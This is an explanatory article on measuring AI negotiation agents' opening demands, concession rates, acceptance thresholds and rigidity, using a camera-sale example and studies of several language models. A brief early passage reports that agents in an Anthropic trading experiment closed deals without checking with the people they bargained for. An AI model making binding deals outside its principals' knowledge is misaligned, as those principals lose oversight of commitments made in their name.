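# Measuring willingness to compromise and bargaining rigidity in AI agents

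## What does it mean for an AI agent to compromise or to bargain hard?

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from an agreement settle its terms, as in a house sale, a pay negotiation or a trade treaty. Each party would rather have some deal than none, but also wants the deal that favours it, so it has to decide how much to give up to reach an agreement. A party that yields on everything gains little from the deal, while one that refuses to yield at all may not get a deal.

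AI agents now face the same decision. An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task on its own, and most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Agents already negotiate supplier contracts for companies, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). In December 2025 the AI developer Anthropic gave 69 of its employees an agent each, all running on its Claude models, and let the agents trade the employees' belongings for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) lists 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, which the agents closed without checking with their principals, the people they bargained for. Such an agent has some tendency to hold out or give way, whether or not anyone chose it.

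### A seller, a buyer and 40 to divide

A seller has a second-hand camera, and a dealer has offered 100 for it, so the seller should accept no less than 100 from anyone else. A buyer should pay at most 140, because a shop sells an equally good camera at that price. The dealer's offer and the shop's camera are the two parties' outside options, meaning what each can get without a deal between them. Negotiation textbooks call an outside option a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The worst terms each party should accept, 100 for the seller and 140 for the buyer, are their reservation values, or walk-away points. Beyond these, each is better off with no deal. If the dealer raises the offer to 110, the seller's reservation value also rises to 110, even though the seller's temperament hasn't changed.

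Any price for the camera between 100 and 140 leaves both parties better off than no deal. This range is the zone of possible agreement. Its width, 40, is the surplus, and a party's surplus share is the fraction of it that the party gets. The seller's share is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*) and the buyer's is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*), where *s* is the seller's limit, *b* is the buyer's limit and *p* is the final price. At a price of 130, the seller gets 30 of the 40, or 75 per cent. If the buyer could pay at most 90, the zone would be empty and the right result would be no sale.

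The parties usually reach a price by alternating offers. One names a price, and they take turns making counteroffers until one accepts, one leaves or time runs out. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain this way for up to ten rounds and hid each side's reservation value from the other. A negotiation that ends without a deal is an impasse. It is a feasible impasse if the zone of possible agreement was not empty, meaning that some deal would have left both parties better off.

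An observer sees only the offers, which can have several causes. A seller may turn down 115 because a dealer is offering 120, because there is plenty of time to sell, or because the seller likes to bargain hard. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a bargainer by four quantities: its reservation value, the payoff of its outside option, its urgency and its strategic stance. Only the strategic stance is close to what people mean by a tough negotiator.

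### The same price by different routes

Suppose the camera sells for 120. Each party has half the surplus, and the price alone gives no clue to how they bargained. All of these negotiations end there:

| Pair | Seller's asks | Buyer's bids | Seller's total concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open hard | 160, 140, 130, 120 | 80, 100, 110, accepts | 40 |
| Both open mildly | 125, 120 | 115, accepts | 5 |
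| Seller never moves | 120, 120, 120, 120 | 80, 100, 110, accepts | 0 |

These sellers are hard to rank from soft to tough. The one who opened at 160 made the highest demand but also the largest concessions, while the one who never moved asked for little but would not accept less. Opening demand, pace of concession and acceptance threshold (the least favourable offer a party will accept at a given moment) can vary independently, so researchers record each of them as well as the final price.

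How the parties reach a deal starts to matter when the partners change. If the hard-opening buyer faces the mild seller, and the seller keeps coming down by 5 a round, the camera sells for 110. Two parties with the same habits tend to settle near the middle whatever those habits are, so their negotiation is weak evidence of how either would do against a partner with different habits.

In one real case from Project Deal, an owner's agent asked for about $75 for a broken folding bike, the buyer's agent countered with $55, and they settled on $65, each having moved by $10. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In another run of the market with the same owner and buyer, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 sold the bike for $38. These prices show a difference between the sellers, but calculating each side's share of the surplus would require knowing the lowest price the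 owner would really have accepted. Experiments in which researchers assign the reservation values avoid this problem, but nobody has a stake in those bargains.

### Firm, rigid, unwilling or unable

People call a negotiator "stubborn" for different reasons. Suppose the seller is asking 135 and the buyer is bidding 115 when the buyer shows the seller a new offer of 118 from another shop. The buyer's reservation value has dropped from 140 to 118, and the zone of possible agreement has shrunk to 100–118.

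Firmness is how much a party holds out for. A firm party opens with a high demand, concedes slowly and sets a high threshold for accepting an offer, but it can still change course. A firm seller who learns that the buyer's ceiling is 118 checks that the offer is genuine and then comes down to about 117, which is still better than the dealer's 100.

Rigidity is firmness that does not respond to new information, the other side's moves or the time left. A rigid seller may still concede in every round, asking 133, then 131, then 129, until the buyer leaves. Zhang and colleagues include simple programs of this type in their comparisons, which concede at a fixed rate of 1, 10 or 30 per cent. The 1 per cent program is both firm and rigid, while the 30 per cent program is just as mechanical but not firm.

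Another seller understands the new offer, believes it, and still refuses anything under 125. This seller is unwilling to compromise. It keeps its acceptance threshold above its reservation value as a matter of policy, and knowingly turns down a profitable deal. That can be sensible. A shop that sells hundreds of cameras may prefer to lose one customer than to let others learn that its prices are negotiable. The agent may also be following its principal's explicit instruction.

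Finally, a seller may reject 117 because it has lost track of its own limit and mistakes the offer for a loss. This seller cannot negotiate, and the same weakness can make it look soft, since it may just as easily accept 95. Bergemann and colleagues write that general-purpose language models sometimes accept deals that leave them worse off than no deal and fail to walk away when no worthwhile deal exists. They attribute this to training that rewards fluency and agreeableness, whereas negotiation requires sticking to a number for many rounds under pressure.

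A single transcript often won't distinguish these cases, but changing the conditions can. Reminding the seller that its limit is 100 should correct the confused seller's behavior but not change the unwilling one's. Evidence about the other shop should change the firm seller's position but not the rigid one's.

An agent can bargain firmly and still be willing to make a deal. In a tournament Bergemann and colleagues ran among five models, the most successful seller opened far above its cost, then conceded in measured steps, and had both the highest surplus share and the highest rate of completed deals. In this sense, a party compromises when it gives something up because agreement on those terms is worth more to it than holding out. A party that gives way to pressure and gains nothing in return is capitulating, though its offers can be exactly the same as those of a party that compromises.

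### What theory says about firmness

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the classic answer to how two parties should divide a surplus. It assumes two highly rational people, equal in bargaining skill, who fully know each other's preferences, and it sets conditions for a reasonable settlement. No other available deal may be better for both. Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway must not change the result. If the situation is symmetrical, the outcome must be too. The only settlement that meets all of these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal.

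For the camera, the product is (*p* − 100)(140 − *p*). At a price of 130 it is 30 × 10 = 300, and it reaches its maximum of 20 × 20 = 400 at 120, where each party gains 20. If the dealer's offer rises to 110, the solution moves to 125, so a better outside option gets the seller a higher price without tougher bargaining. The theory leaves out firmness because Nash assumed that the bargainers were equally skilled. This makes 120 a useful baseline, since a seller who regularly gets 130 when the dealer offers 100 is doing something that Nash's idealised bargainers do not do.

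Ariel Rubinstein, in an article of 1982, modelled the offers themselves. Two parties take turns to propose a division, and every round of delay makes the surplus worth less to them. A discount factor δ measures this: with δ = 0.9, a gain one round from now is worth 90 per cent of the same gain today. Each party then offers the other exactly what the other could get by refusing and waiting a round, and no more. Solving these conditions together gives the seller, if the seller proposes first, a share of

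(1 − δ_buyer) / (1 − δ_seller × δ_buyer).

With δ = 0.9 on both sides, the seller gets about 53 per cent and the camera costs roughly 121. The seller's small advantage comes from moving first, and it vanishes as both sides become more patient. If the seller is patient (0.95) and the buyer is in a hurry (0.8), the seller's share rises to 83 per cent and the price to about 133. Bargaining power here is patience, meaning the ability to wait without losing much. There is some evidence for this from people. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study by Backus and others of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers paid less. A software agent does not get tired or need the camera itself, so any impatience it shows must come from its principal's deadline, the number of rounds allowed, or habits it picked up in training.

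In Rubinstein's model the parties agree on the first offer, and in Nash's they always agree. Neither model allows for a missed deal, because both assume that each side knows what the other wants. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, dropped that assumption. In their model, each party knows its own valuation and regards the other's as a random draw from some range. The ranges overlap, either party may refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. They proved that under these conditions no bargaining procedure can complete every trade in which the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

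Each side can gain by exaggerating how good a deal it needs. A seller who needs 100 does better to act as if it needs 110, provided the deal still goes through. A bargaining procedure can discourage this only if exaggerating carries the risk that a worthwhile deal will fail.

Myerson and Satterthwaite derived the trading procedure with the highest expected gains for a buyer and seller whose valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere in the same range. It completes a trade only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter of the range. This rule implies that 7 in 16 worthwhile trades fail. They are the least valuable ones, and together they account for about 16 per cent of the possible gains.

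Suppose the camera's seller and buyer each know only that the other's valuation lies between 0 and 200. Even under the best possible rules, they trade only if the buyer values the camera at least 50 more than the seller does, and here the difference is 40. In one game that achieves this best result, both name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. The seller's best strategy is to name about 117 and the buyer's is to name 110, so there is no sale. If each instead knows that the other's valuation lies between 80 and 180, they name about 118 and 128 and trade at 123. Knowing more about each other lets them trade, even though their reservation values are the same and neither has become more accommodating.

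An impasse is therefore not in itself evidence of a fault, though some impasses are mistakes. If everyone knows that the seller's minimum is at most 110 and the buyer's maximum is at least 130, a posted price of 120 always works, and a pair that fails to agree has made a mistake. The theorem also applies only to parties that each pursue their own gain. Two agents that truthfully told each other their limits, such as 100 and 140, would never miss a worthwhile trade, but an honest agent of this kind would do badly against one that lied.

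### Why researchers measure this in AI agents

People who hire a human negotiator can usually watch, complain or hire another, but the employees in Project Deal did not notice when they had the weaker agent. Haiku's clients got worse prices on average than Opus's clients, yet the two groups rated the fairness of their deals almost the same, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 is even-handed. Instructions may not give principals much control either. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up market in which agents exchanged books, the researchers re-ran the trading dozens of times and found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. If instructions do have little effect, principals choose much of an agent's bargaining manner when they choose the model. Anthropic has asked law firms how an agent can be loyal to its client without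 disregarding the other side's interests, as Colliander (2026) reported in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, citing the *Financial Times*.

The other reason is that a few language models may come to negotiate for a great many buyers and sellers. Human negotiators differ, so a seller who is too demanding for one buyer can try the next, but with so few models the next buyer could be a copy of the last. Even different models resemble each other more than people do. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared picks on twelve topics and found that two different models agreed 37 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent for human participants. Separate experiments are needed to test whether models' bargaining habits are as uniform, since haggling is different from picking an option. The camera example shows why uniformity would matter. Suppose a model always holds out for 60 per cent of the surplus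 and has correctly guessed the other side's limit. This gets it a good price from a more yielding partner. But if it is selling to its own copy, it insists on at least 124 while the copy refuses to pay more than 116, and there is no sale.

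## How are opening demands, concessions and acceptance thresholds turned into numbers?

Suppose the camera's seller and buyer start further apart, but their reservation values are still 100 and 140. The seller asks 180, 150, 130 and 125, while the buyer bids 80, 100 and 115 and then accepts 125. A researcher who assigned the reservation values can work out from these offers how hard each side bargained. There are several ways to do this, and some published measures do not capture what their names suggest.

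### Opening demands

Bergemann and colleagues divide the seller's first ask by the seller's reservation value, so an ask of 180 with a reservation value of 100 gives 180/100 = 1.8. They measure how far the buyer's first bid falls below the asking price, as a fraction of that price, and how far it falls below the buyer's own limit, as a fraction of that limit. For a bid of 80 and a limit of 140, these are (180 − 80)/180 = 0.56 and (140 − 80)/140 = 0.43. On all three measures, a higher number means a more demanding opening.

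The cut from the asking price depends partly on the seller. If the seller had opened at 120, the same bid of 80 would have been a cut of only 0.33, making the buyer look milder, though the margin would still be 0.43. The cut can therefore be used to compare buyers only if they all face the same asking prices. Zhang and colleagues remove the partner's influence by having every agent bargain with the same simulated partner in the same 1,800 negotiations. The partner is a program whose limit, urgency and rules for conceding are set by the researchers.

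The seller's ratio depends on how the researchers chose the limits. In Bergemann and colleagues' experiment, the seller's limit is between 60 and 90 per cent of the item's lowest recorded price. Goods from the classified-ads site Craigslist have only one listed price, so the researchers set the lowest price at half of it. A seller that opens at the posted price therefore has a ratio between 2.2 and 3.3, and even a ratio of 2 means that the seller opened below the posted price.

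The ratio also shrinks as prices grow. If both limits were 1,000 higher and the seller asked 1,180, the ratio would fall from 1.8 to 1.07, though the seller would still be asking for 80 more than its limit and the zone of possible agreement would still be 40 wide. Dividing the 80 by the width of the zone gives 2 in both cases, so this measure is better for comparing cheap and expensive goods.

### Concession rates and surplus shares

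Bergemann and colleagues define a party's concession rate as the share of the gap between its current offer and its limit that it closes with its next offer. For a seller with limit *s* it is (*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₊₁)/(*p*ₜ − *s*), and for a buyer with limit *b* it is (*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)/(*b* − *p*ₜ), where *p*ₜ is the party's own offer in round *t*.

| Round | Seller asks | Buyer responds | Seller's concession rate | Buyer's concession rate |
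|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | bids 80 | | |
| 2 | 150 | bids 100 | 30/80 = 0.375 | 20/60 = 0.33 |
| 3 | 130 | bids 115 | 20/50 = 0.40 | 15/40 = 0.375 |
| 4 | 125 | accepts | 5/30 = 0.17 | |

By accepting 125 the buyer gives up another 10 of its remaining 25, but the formula covers only offers and leaves this out.

Because the rate is relative to the remaining room, it can give a different impression from the prices. A seller with a limit of 100 who comes down from 180 by 20 every round has rates of 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 and 1, which seem to show rapidly weakening resistance although the price falls by the same amount each time. If the seller instead gives up a steady 30 per cent of the remaining room, it asks 180, 156, 139 and 127, and seems to be growing more rigid. The rate also depends on a limit that outsiders rarely know. If the seller's limit were 120, the step from 130 to 125 would be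 a concession of 0.5 instead of 0.17. The formula gives meaningless results for an agent that has already gone past its own limit. A buyer who can pay 140 and raises its bid from 145 to 150 gets a rate of −1, as if it had lowered its bid.

In their list of definitions, Bergemann and colleagues describe a higher concession rate as aggressive bargaining. But by their formula a higher rate means conceding faster, and in discussing their results they call the buyer with the highest rate accommodating.

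The surplus share measures the result. At a price of 125, the buyer gets (140 − 125)/40 = 0.375 of the surplus and the seller gets 0.625. The seller did better even though it conceded 55 in total and the buyer only 45, because the seller had started further from its limit. Researchers who compared only the size of the concessions would have wrongly concluded that the buyer did better.

### Concession curves

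Instead of a rate for every round, a single curve can describe how a party's offers move over time. Computer scientists wrote such curves for negotiating programs long before language models existed. The standard ones come from Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*. In their model an agent has a range of acceptable values and a deadline, and by time *t* it has given up a fraction α of the range:

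α(*t*) = κ + (1 − κ)(*t*/*t*_max)^(1/β).

κ is the fraction the agent gives up in its first offer, *t*_max is the deadline, and β sets the shape of the curve. The agent reaches its reservation value at the deadline for any β.

Suppose κ is 0 and the seller's range runs from 180 down to 100. With β = 0.5 the exponent 1/β is 2, so halfway to the deadline the seller has given up 0.5² = 25 per cent of the range and asks 160. With β = 2 the exponent is 0.5, and the seller has already given up 71 per cent and asks 123. Faratin and colleagues call an agent that concedes late (β below 1) "Boulware", after a General Electric executive known for making unions one offer and sticking to it. They call an agent that concedes early (β above 1) "Conceder".

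These labels are easy to get backwards. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, write the same kind of curve with the exponent 1/*e*, but say that *e* below 1 describes the early conceder and *e* above 1 the late one. The 1998 paper and a companion paper by the same three computer scientists, *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, have it the other way round, and the arithmetic at half-time confirms their version. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, make a similar mistake about an acceptance threshold that shrinks in proportion to (1 − *t*/*T*)^γ. They say that with γ above 1 it falls slowly at first and quickly later, but with γ = 2 it has lost 75 per cent of its height by half-time. Putting the half-time value into the formula shows whether an agent described as a "late conceder" is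 one.

The shape also depends on the deadline. If the camera's seller had four rounds, its second and third asking prices imply a β close to 1, which means steady concessions. If it had ten, the same prices imply a β between 2 and 3, which means it conceded early. Bergemann and colleagues allow ten rounds, but most negotiations end sooner, so β would describe offers that an agent planned but never made.

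A good fit does not show that the approaching deadline caused the concessions. Faratin and colleagues also describe programs that imitate the other side, for example by matching its last concession in money. The camera's seller did this when the buyer went up by 20, coming down from 150 to 130. In the next round the buyer went up by 15 and the seller came down by only 5, so imitation doesn't explain everything either. One negotiation cannot show what caused the concessions. Researchers would have to vary the buyer's concessions while keeping the deadline the same, and see whether the seller's offers changed.

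Builders of negotiating software choose β to suit the stakes. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes a program that negotiates with truckers for a freight broker. It sets β to 3 divided by the percentage gap between its lowest rate and its target. If the gap is 1 per cent, β is 3 and the program gives way early to secure the truck. If the gap is 15 per cent, β is 0.2 and the program holds out. The same program would look soft on one load and tough on the next, so comparing agents by their fitted β requires the same stakes for each.

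### The Concession-Rigidity Index

Some negotiators hold still, then move, then hold still again, and a curve with a single exponent cannot bend both ways. Shah and colleagues therefore fit an S-shaped curve to each party's offers:

*y*(*x*) = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. The offers *y* run between *d* − *b* and *d* + *b*. The parameter *a* sets how abruptly they change, and *c* helps determine the round in which they change fastest. Shah and colleagues used this curve to compare people with four OpenAI models in negotiations over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000.

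The curve with *a* = −0.91, *b* = 36, *c* = −1.54 and *d* = 160 passes through all four of the camera seller's asks, but four adjustable numbers can often match four offers exactly, and countless curves match the buyer's three bids. The house negotiations lasted only about five or six turns, so their fits also rest on few points. Shah and colleagues suggest that the curve's two ends match the negotiators' reservation prices, but the ends of this seller's curve are 124 and 196, and the seller's limit is 100. They also report *d* as the opening position, but the seller opened at 180 and never asked for 160. In the house data, the median *d* for human buyers is $230,500, slightly more than the median price they paid, which is hard to reconcile with an opening bid.

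From the fitted curve they compute the Concession-Rigidity Index:

CRI = 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*),

where *T* is the number of rounds. The term 1.32/|*a*| is meant to be the length of the period of rapid concessions, so the index is the share of the negotiation outside it. For the camera's seller this period lasts 1.45 of the 4 rounds, and the index is 0.64.

Shah and colleagues also describe the index in another way, as the fraction of turns in which an agent refuses to concede or repeats an earlier offer. The camera's seller conceded every time, so by that description its rigidity is 0. These are different quantities, and other sellers show how far apart they can be:

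| Seller's asks | CRI from the formula | Fraction of moves without a concession |
|---|---|---|
| 180, 150, 130, 125 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 135, 133, 131, 129 | far below 0 | 0 |
| 180, 180, 130, 130 | close to 1 | 0.67 |
| 120, 120, 120, 120 | undefined | 1 |

The second seller barely moves but scores as the most flexible. The third gives up 50 in a single step and scores as almost perfectly rigid. The last never moves, so any value of *a* fits its offers and the formula gives no result. The index measures how concentrated the concessions are in time. It does not include *b*, so it does not show whether a party gave up 1 or 100.

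Shah and colleagues give the index a range of 0 to 1, but it falls below 0 when concessions are slow and steady. It is negative whenever |*a*|*T* is less than 1.32. For example, with *a* = 0.2 and *T* = 6, it is 1 − 1.32/1.2 = −0.1.

Shah and colleagues derive the constant 1.32 from the points where the curve is half as steep as at its middle. But those points lie 0.88/|*a*| on either side of the middle, which would make the constant 1.76 and the seller's score 0.52. The points they use, 0.66/|*a*| on either side, are where the curve bends most sharply. Either choice would be defensible, but scores computed with different constants are not comparable.

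In an appendix they propose a replacement, CRI*, which is 1 minus the share of the negotiation during which the agent concedes at 10 per cent or more of its own top speed. They write that it takes the size of the concessions into account, but dividing by the agent's top speed cancels *b* out again. With its asks numbered 1 to 4, the camera's seller scores about 0.08 on CRI*, compared with 0.64 on the original index.

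They also report "burstiness", the peak speed of concession, which for the camera's seller is |*a*| × *b*, or about 33 per round. Burstiness does reflect the size of the concession. However, they rescale *a* and *b* to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations in their data before multiplying them, so one extreme negotiation changes all the scores, and burstiness cannot be compared between studies.

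For most purposes, the concession rate in each round and the number of repeated offers are more informative than the index, and neither requires fitting a curve. None of these numbers measures rigidity in the sense of failing to respond, which can be observed only when the conditions change.

### Acceptance thresholds

A single negotiation shows a party's acceptance threshold only roughly. The camera buyer rejected 130 and then accepted 125, so the most it would pay was less than 130 in the third round and at least 125 in the fourth. The threshold may have moved in between, perhaps because time was running out. In Faratin and colleagues' model, the threshold moves throughout the negotiation, because an agent accepts any offer at least as good as the one it is about to make. If the buyer followed that rule, its next bid would have been 125 or more.

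An acceptance threshold is easier to measure if researchers vary only the offer and repeat each question many times, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) did this with the ultimatum game in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything, so any positive share is better than refusing. The researchers had Google's small Gemma-7B model play with sums from 2 to 10 and ran each setting 100 times. They used the "switching point", the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time, as the threshold.

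Applied to the camera, the method would present the same buyer's agent, at the same point in the conversation, with different prices. Suppose that out of 100 tries each, it accepts 97 times at 110, 90 times at 115, 73 at 120, 44 at 125, 18 at 130 and 6 at 135. For a buyer, the switching point is the highest price that it accepts more than half the time, which here is 120. This rule can only pick a price that the researchers tried. A fitted curve can fall between them:

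P(accept *p*) = 1/(1 + e^(*k*(*p* − θ))).

In this formula θ is the price at which the buyer accepts half the time, and *k* is how sharply acceptance drops around that price. A buyer with a smaller *k* has a less clear cut-off, and its answers are closer to chance. These figures give θ = 124 and *k* = 0.25. The buyer's threshold is therefore 16 below its reservation value of 140, and this gap is a measure of how firm the buyer is. With 100 tries, the 44 acceptances at 125 are uncertain by about 5 either way, so they are not clearly fewer than half.

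The curve assumes that an extra 5 matters as much at 110 as at 800, which may not be true of every model. *PriceBench* (2026) examined how language models that act as booking agents respond to price. Among the 21 models that preferred lower prices, a straight-line response fit 10 best, a logarithmic response, which depends on proportional differences in price, fit another 10 best, and the two tied on one. If bargaining agents differ in the same way, researchers should choose the form of the curve separately for each model, especially when prices vary widely.

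The spacing of offers can distort what a threshold seems to show. Corazzini and colleagues found that Gemma's switching point was close to 1, meaning that it accepted any positive share. From the thresholds, they estimated α, the strength of the model's dislike of getting less than the other player, at 0.454. In the formula they use, a player who accepts 1 out of 10 must have an α of at most 1/8, because otherwise rejecting would be better, but a player who accepts 1 out of 3 can have any α up to 1. With whole-number offers and small sums, a model that accepts everything can thus appear to have a moderate dislike of unfairness.

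Asking the model directly takes less work. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt in which another player will divide $100 and the model has to state the smallest amount it would accept. The answer is a single number, but the model may not act on it when a real offer arrives. A buyer's agent might say that it would pay up to 120 and then accept 130 under pressure. When the stated and observed thresholds differ, the observed one predicts which deals the agent will make.

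### Failed, hypothetical and backward offers

Bergemann and colleagues compute concession rates only for negotiations that ended in a valid deal. This leaves out the most rigid cases, because refusing to concede is one of the main reasons deals fail. Suppose a seller concedes at an average rate of 0.31 in six negotiations that succeed and 0.02 in four that fail because the buyer gives up. The reported rate is 0.31, but the average over all ten is 0.19. Unlike a surplus share, a concession rate can be calculated from offers without a final price, so failed negotiations can be included. Failed negotiations should be reported separately according to whether a worthwhile deal existed, since holding firm is right when there was none.

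The freight experiment of Nguyen and colleagues shows how much leaving out failed negotiations can change a comparison. They measured the broker's savings as the share of the price range it kept, and counted only completed deals. A broker that conceded late (β = 0.6) kept 0.722 on average, against 0.636 for one that conceded early (β = 2), but it closed 66.0 per cent of its negotiations, against 72.3 per cent. Counting failures as zero savings lowers the averages to 0.477 and 0.460, which removes most of the late conceder's advantage. Some of the original gap came from the toughest truckers, whom the researchers programmed to hardly move. The late conceder made no deals with them, so they were left out of its average, while the early conceder closed 10.8 per cent of its negotiations with them on poor terms, which lowered its average.

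Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring an agent over every negotiation in which a worthwhile deal was possible. The score is the agent's agreement rate multiplied by its average share of the surplus in the deals it made. A buyer who gets 0.375 of the surplus when it makes a deal, but closes only eight of ten such negotiations, scores 0.30, less than a softer buyer who gets 0.32 every time.

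Before doing any of this arithmetic, researchers must decide what counts as an offer. Suppose the camera's seller is asking 150 and remarks that worn-out cameras like this sometimes go for 110. A program that picks prices out of the text could record an offer of 110, a concession rate of 0.8, and then a jump back up when the seller asks 130. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this by giving their agents separate tool calls (software commands) for making an offer, answering one, sending a message and leaving. Agents can propose a price only through the offer command, but they can still argue and bluff in messages. Shah and colleagues had their models state a current offer alongside every message. This also removes the ambiguity, but an agent that only asks a question has to repeat its last price, so researchers who count repeated offers would mistake the question for stubbornness.

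Finally, offers can move backwards, with a seller raising its price or a buyer lowering its bid, and sometimes this is a sensible reaction to new information. For example, a buyer's bids might climb steadily from 80 towards 140 over ten rounds. After bidding 110 in round 5, it learns that the shop has cut its price to 118. With 118 as the new limit, the same schedule puts its next bid at about 103. Nguyen and colleagues point out that truckers see such a retreat as bad faith, so their program carries on from its last bid, or repeats it if it is already above the new target. The program repeated bids in only 680 of 21,000 negotiations, but in those the repetition lasted 3.7 rounds on average. Judged by its offers alone, the program would seem rigid, even though it had taken in the new information and was repeating its bid to avoid a show of bad faith.

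Language models also make backward offers when no such rule prevents them. Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, set prices as the broker without telling it to avoid these offers, and it made 2.64 of them per negotiation. The broker's target changed only once in each negotiation, so that change can hardly explain them all.

Experiments differ in how they treat offers that take back an earlier concession. Zhang and colleagues forbid them. In the market that de Avila-Armenta and colleagues simulated, an agent that made one forfeited the negotiation, so an erratic agent would fail to reach deals and could be mistaken for a firm one. Bergemann and colleagues record them as negative concession rates, so a seller who goes from 130 back up to 135 gets a rate of −0.17 for that round. This preserves the most information, as long as they do not average the negative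 rates with the positive ones, because an agent that swings back and forth could then have the same average as one that hardly moves.

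## How do current language models bargain on these measures?

A model's scores depend on its opponent, because each offer is partly a reply to the other side. Researchers have paired language models with copies of themselves, other models and rule-based programs, and have compared the models with people.

Self-play, in which a model bargains with a copy of itself, is easy to run but hard to interpret. If two copies of a model keep settling on 110 for the camera, the buyer gets 75 per cent of the surplus, but the price doesn't show whether the model is a tough buyer or a soft seller. Cross-play, in which different models bargain with each other, can distinguish these, because a soft seller does badly against most buyers. But it only ranks models within the group, and a model that is good at exploiting soft sellers will rank higher if the group has many of them.

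A scripted opponent is the same for every model, but it can react only in ways its programmers anticipated. A scripted seller, for example, never acts offended unless someone has written a rule for it. Many principals care most about how a model bargains with people, but experiments do not always pair the two. Comparing people who bargained with each other to models that bargained with each other shows how the two groups differ, but not which would do better in a negotiation between them.

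### Five models against each other

Bergemann and colleagues ran their round-robin with five models that were current in 2025: o3 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. All 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 items, which makes 15,000 negotiations. For 400 of the items a worthwhile deal existed, and on those the models did as follows:

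| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | about 94% | 49.6% | about 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

The surplus shares are averages over completed deals, and DeepSeek-V3's deal rates follow from its other scores.

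In both roles, o3 had the highest surplus share and the highest deal rate. It stood out most in its opening demands as a seller, which averaged 3.04 times its reservation value, compared with 1.97 to 2.14 times for the other four models. On the Craigslist goods, a seller who asked the posted price would average about 2.7 times the reservation value, so o3 probably asked more than the posted price and the others considerably less.

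o3 then came down faster than any other seller, giving up 55 per cent of the remaining gap between its ask and its limit with each offer, so on concession rate alone it would rank as the softest of the five. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up the least, 43 per cent. For the camera, where the seller's limit is 100, o3's averages give asks of 304, 192, 141 and 119. A seller that opens at 200 and concedes at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate asks 200, 157, 132 and 119. The two reach the same price after three concessions, but o3 asks for more until then, so a buyer who accepts early pays it more.

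When o3 sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it took 88.4 per cent of the surplus, and when it sold to a copy of itself, it took 67.7 per cent. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this pattern as a way of charging each buyer as much as that buyer will pay. The seller always names the first price in this experiment, but that alone doesn't explain the sellers' advantage, because the seller got only 51.5 per cent when DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself.

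Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer. It gave up 67 per cent of its remaining room with each offer, against 47 per cent for o3, and its negotiations were the shortest, at 5.7 rounds on average. It paid more and also closed the fewest deals. The experiment does not show why, but it may have run out of room to concede too early. Suppose the camera's buyer, who can pay 140, opens at 60. At Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate its next bids are 114, 131 and 137, so after three concessions it has almost nothing left to offer a seller who is still coming down from a high opening. At o3's rate the bids are 98, 118 and 128. If a buyer leaves once it has nothing left to give, it misses deals that a slower buyer would have reached.

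Gemini 2.5 Pro, the slowest seller to concede, lost some deals by holding firm and had the lowest deal rate among the sellers, at 91.7 per cent. It still gained more overall than GPT-4.1, which closed more deals. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 72.6 per cent of the surplus when it reached a deal, or 66.6 per cent across all negotiations, compared with 54.9 per cent for GPT-4.1.

The gaps between models also depend on how much the buyer values the goods. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 17 per cent of the surplus when its reservation value was in the lowest fifth and 30 per cent when it was in the highest, where the zone of possible agreement is usually wider. The o3 model got between 44 and 50 per cent in every fifth. An experiment with only expensive goods would therefore have made Gemini 2.5 Flash look like a better buyer than it is.

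Two features of the design favour hard bargaining. First, the prompt advised every model to open aggressively, make smaller and smaller concessions, and walk away when appropriate. All the models had the same advice, so the differences between them are real, but o3 may have ranked first partly because it followed the advice better. How the five would bargain without it is unknown. Second, there was no penalty for waiting apart from the ten-round limit, so a patient agent lost nothing by holding out.

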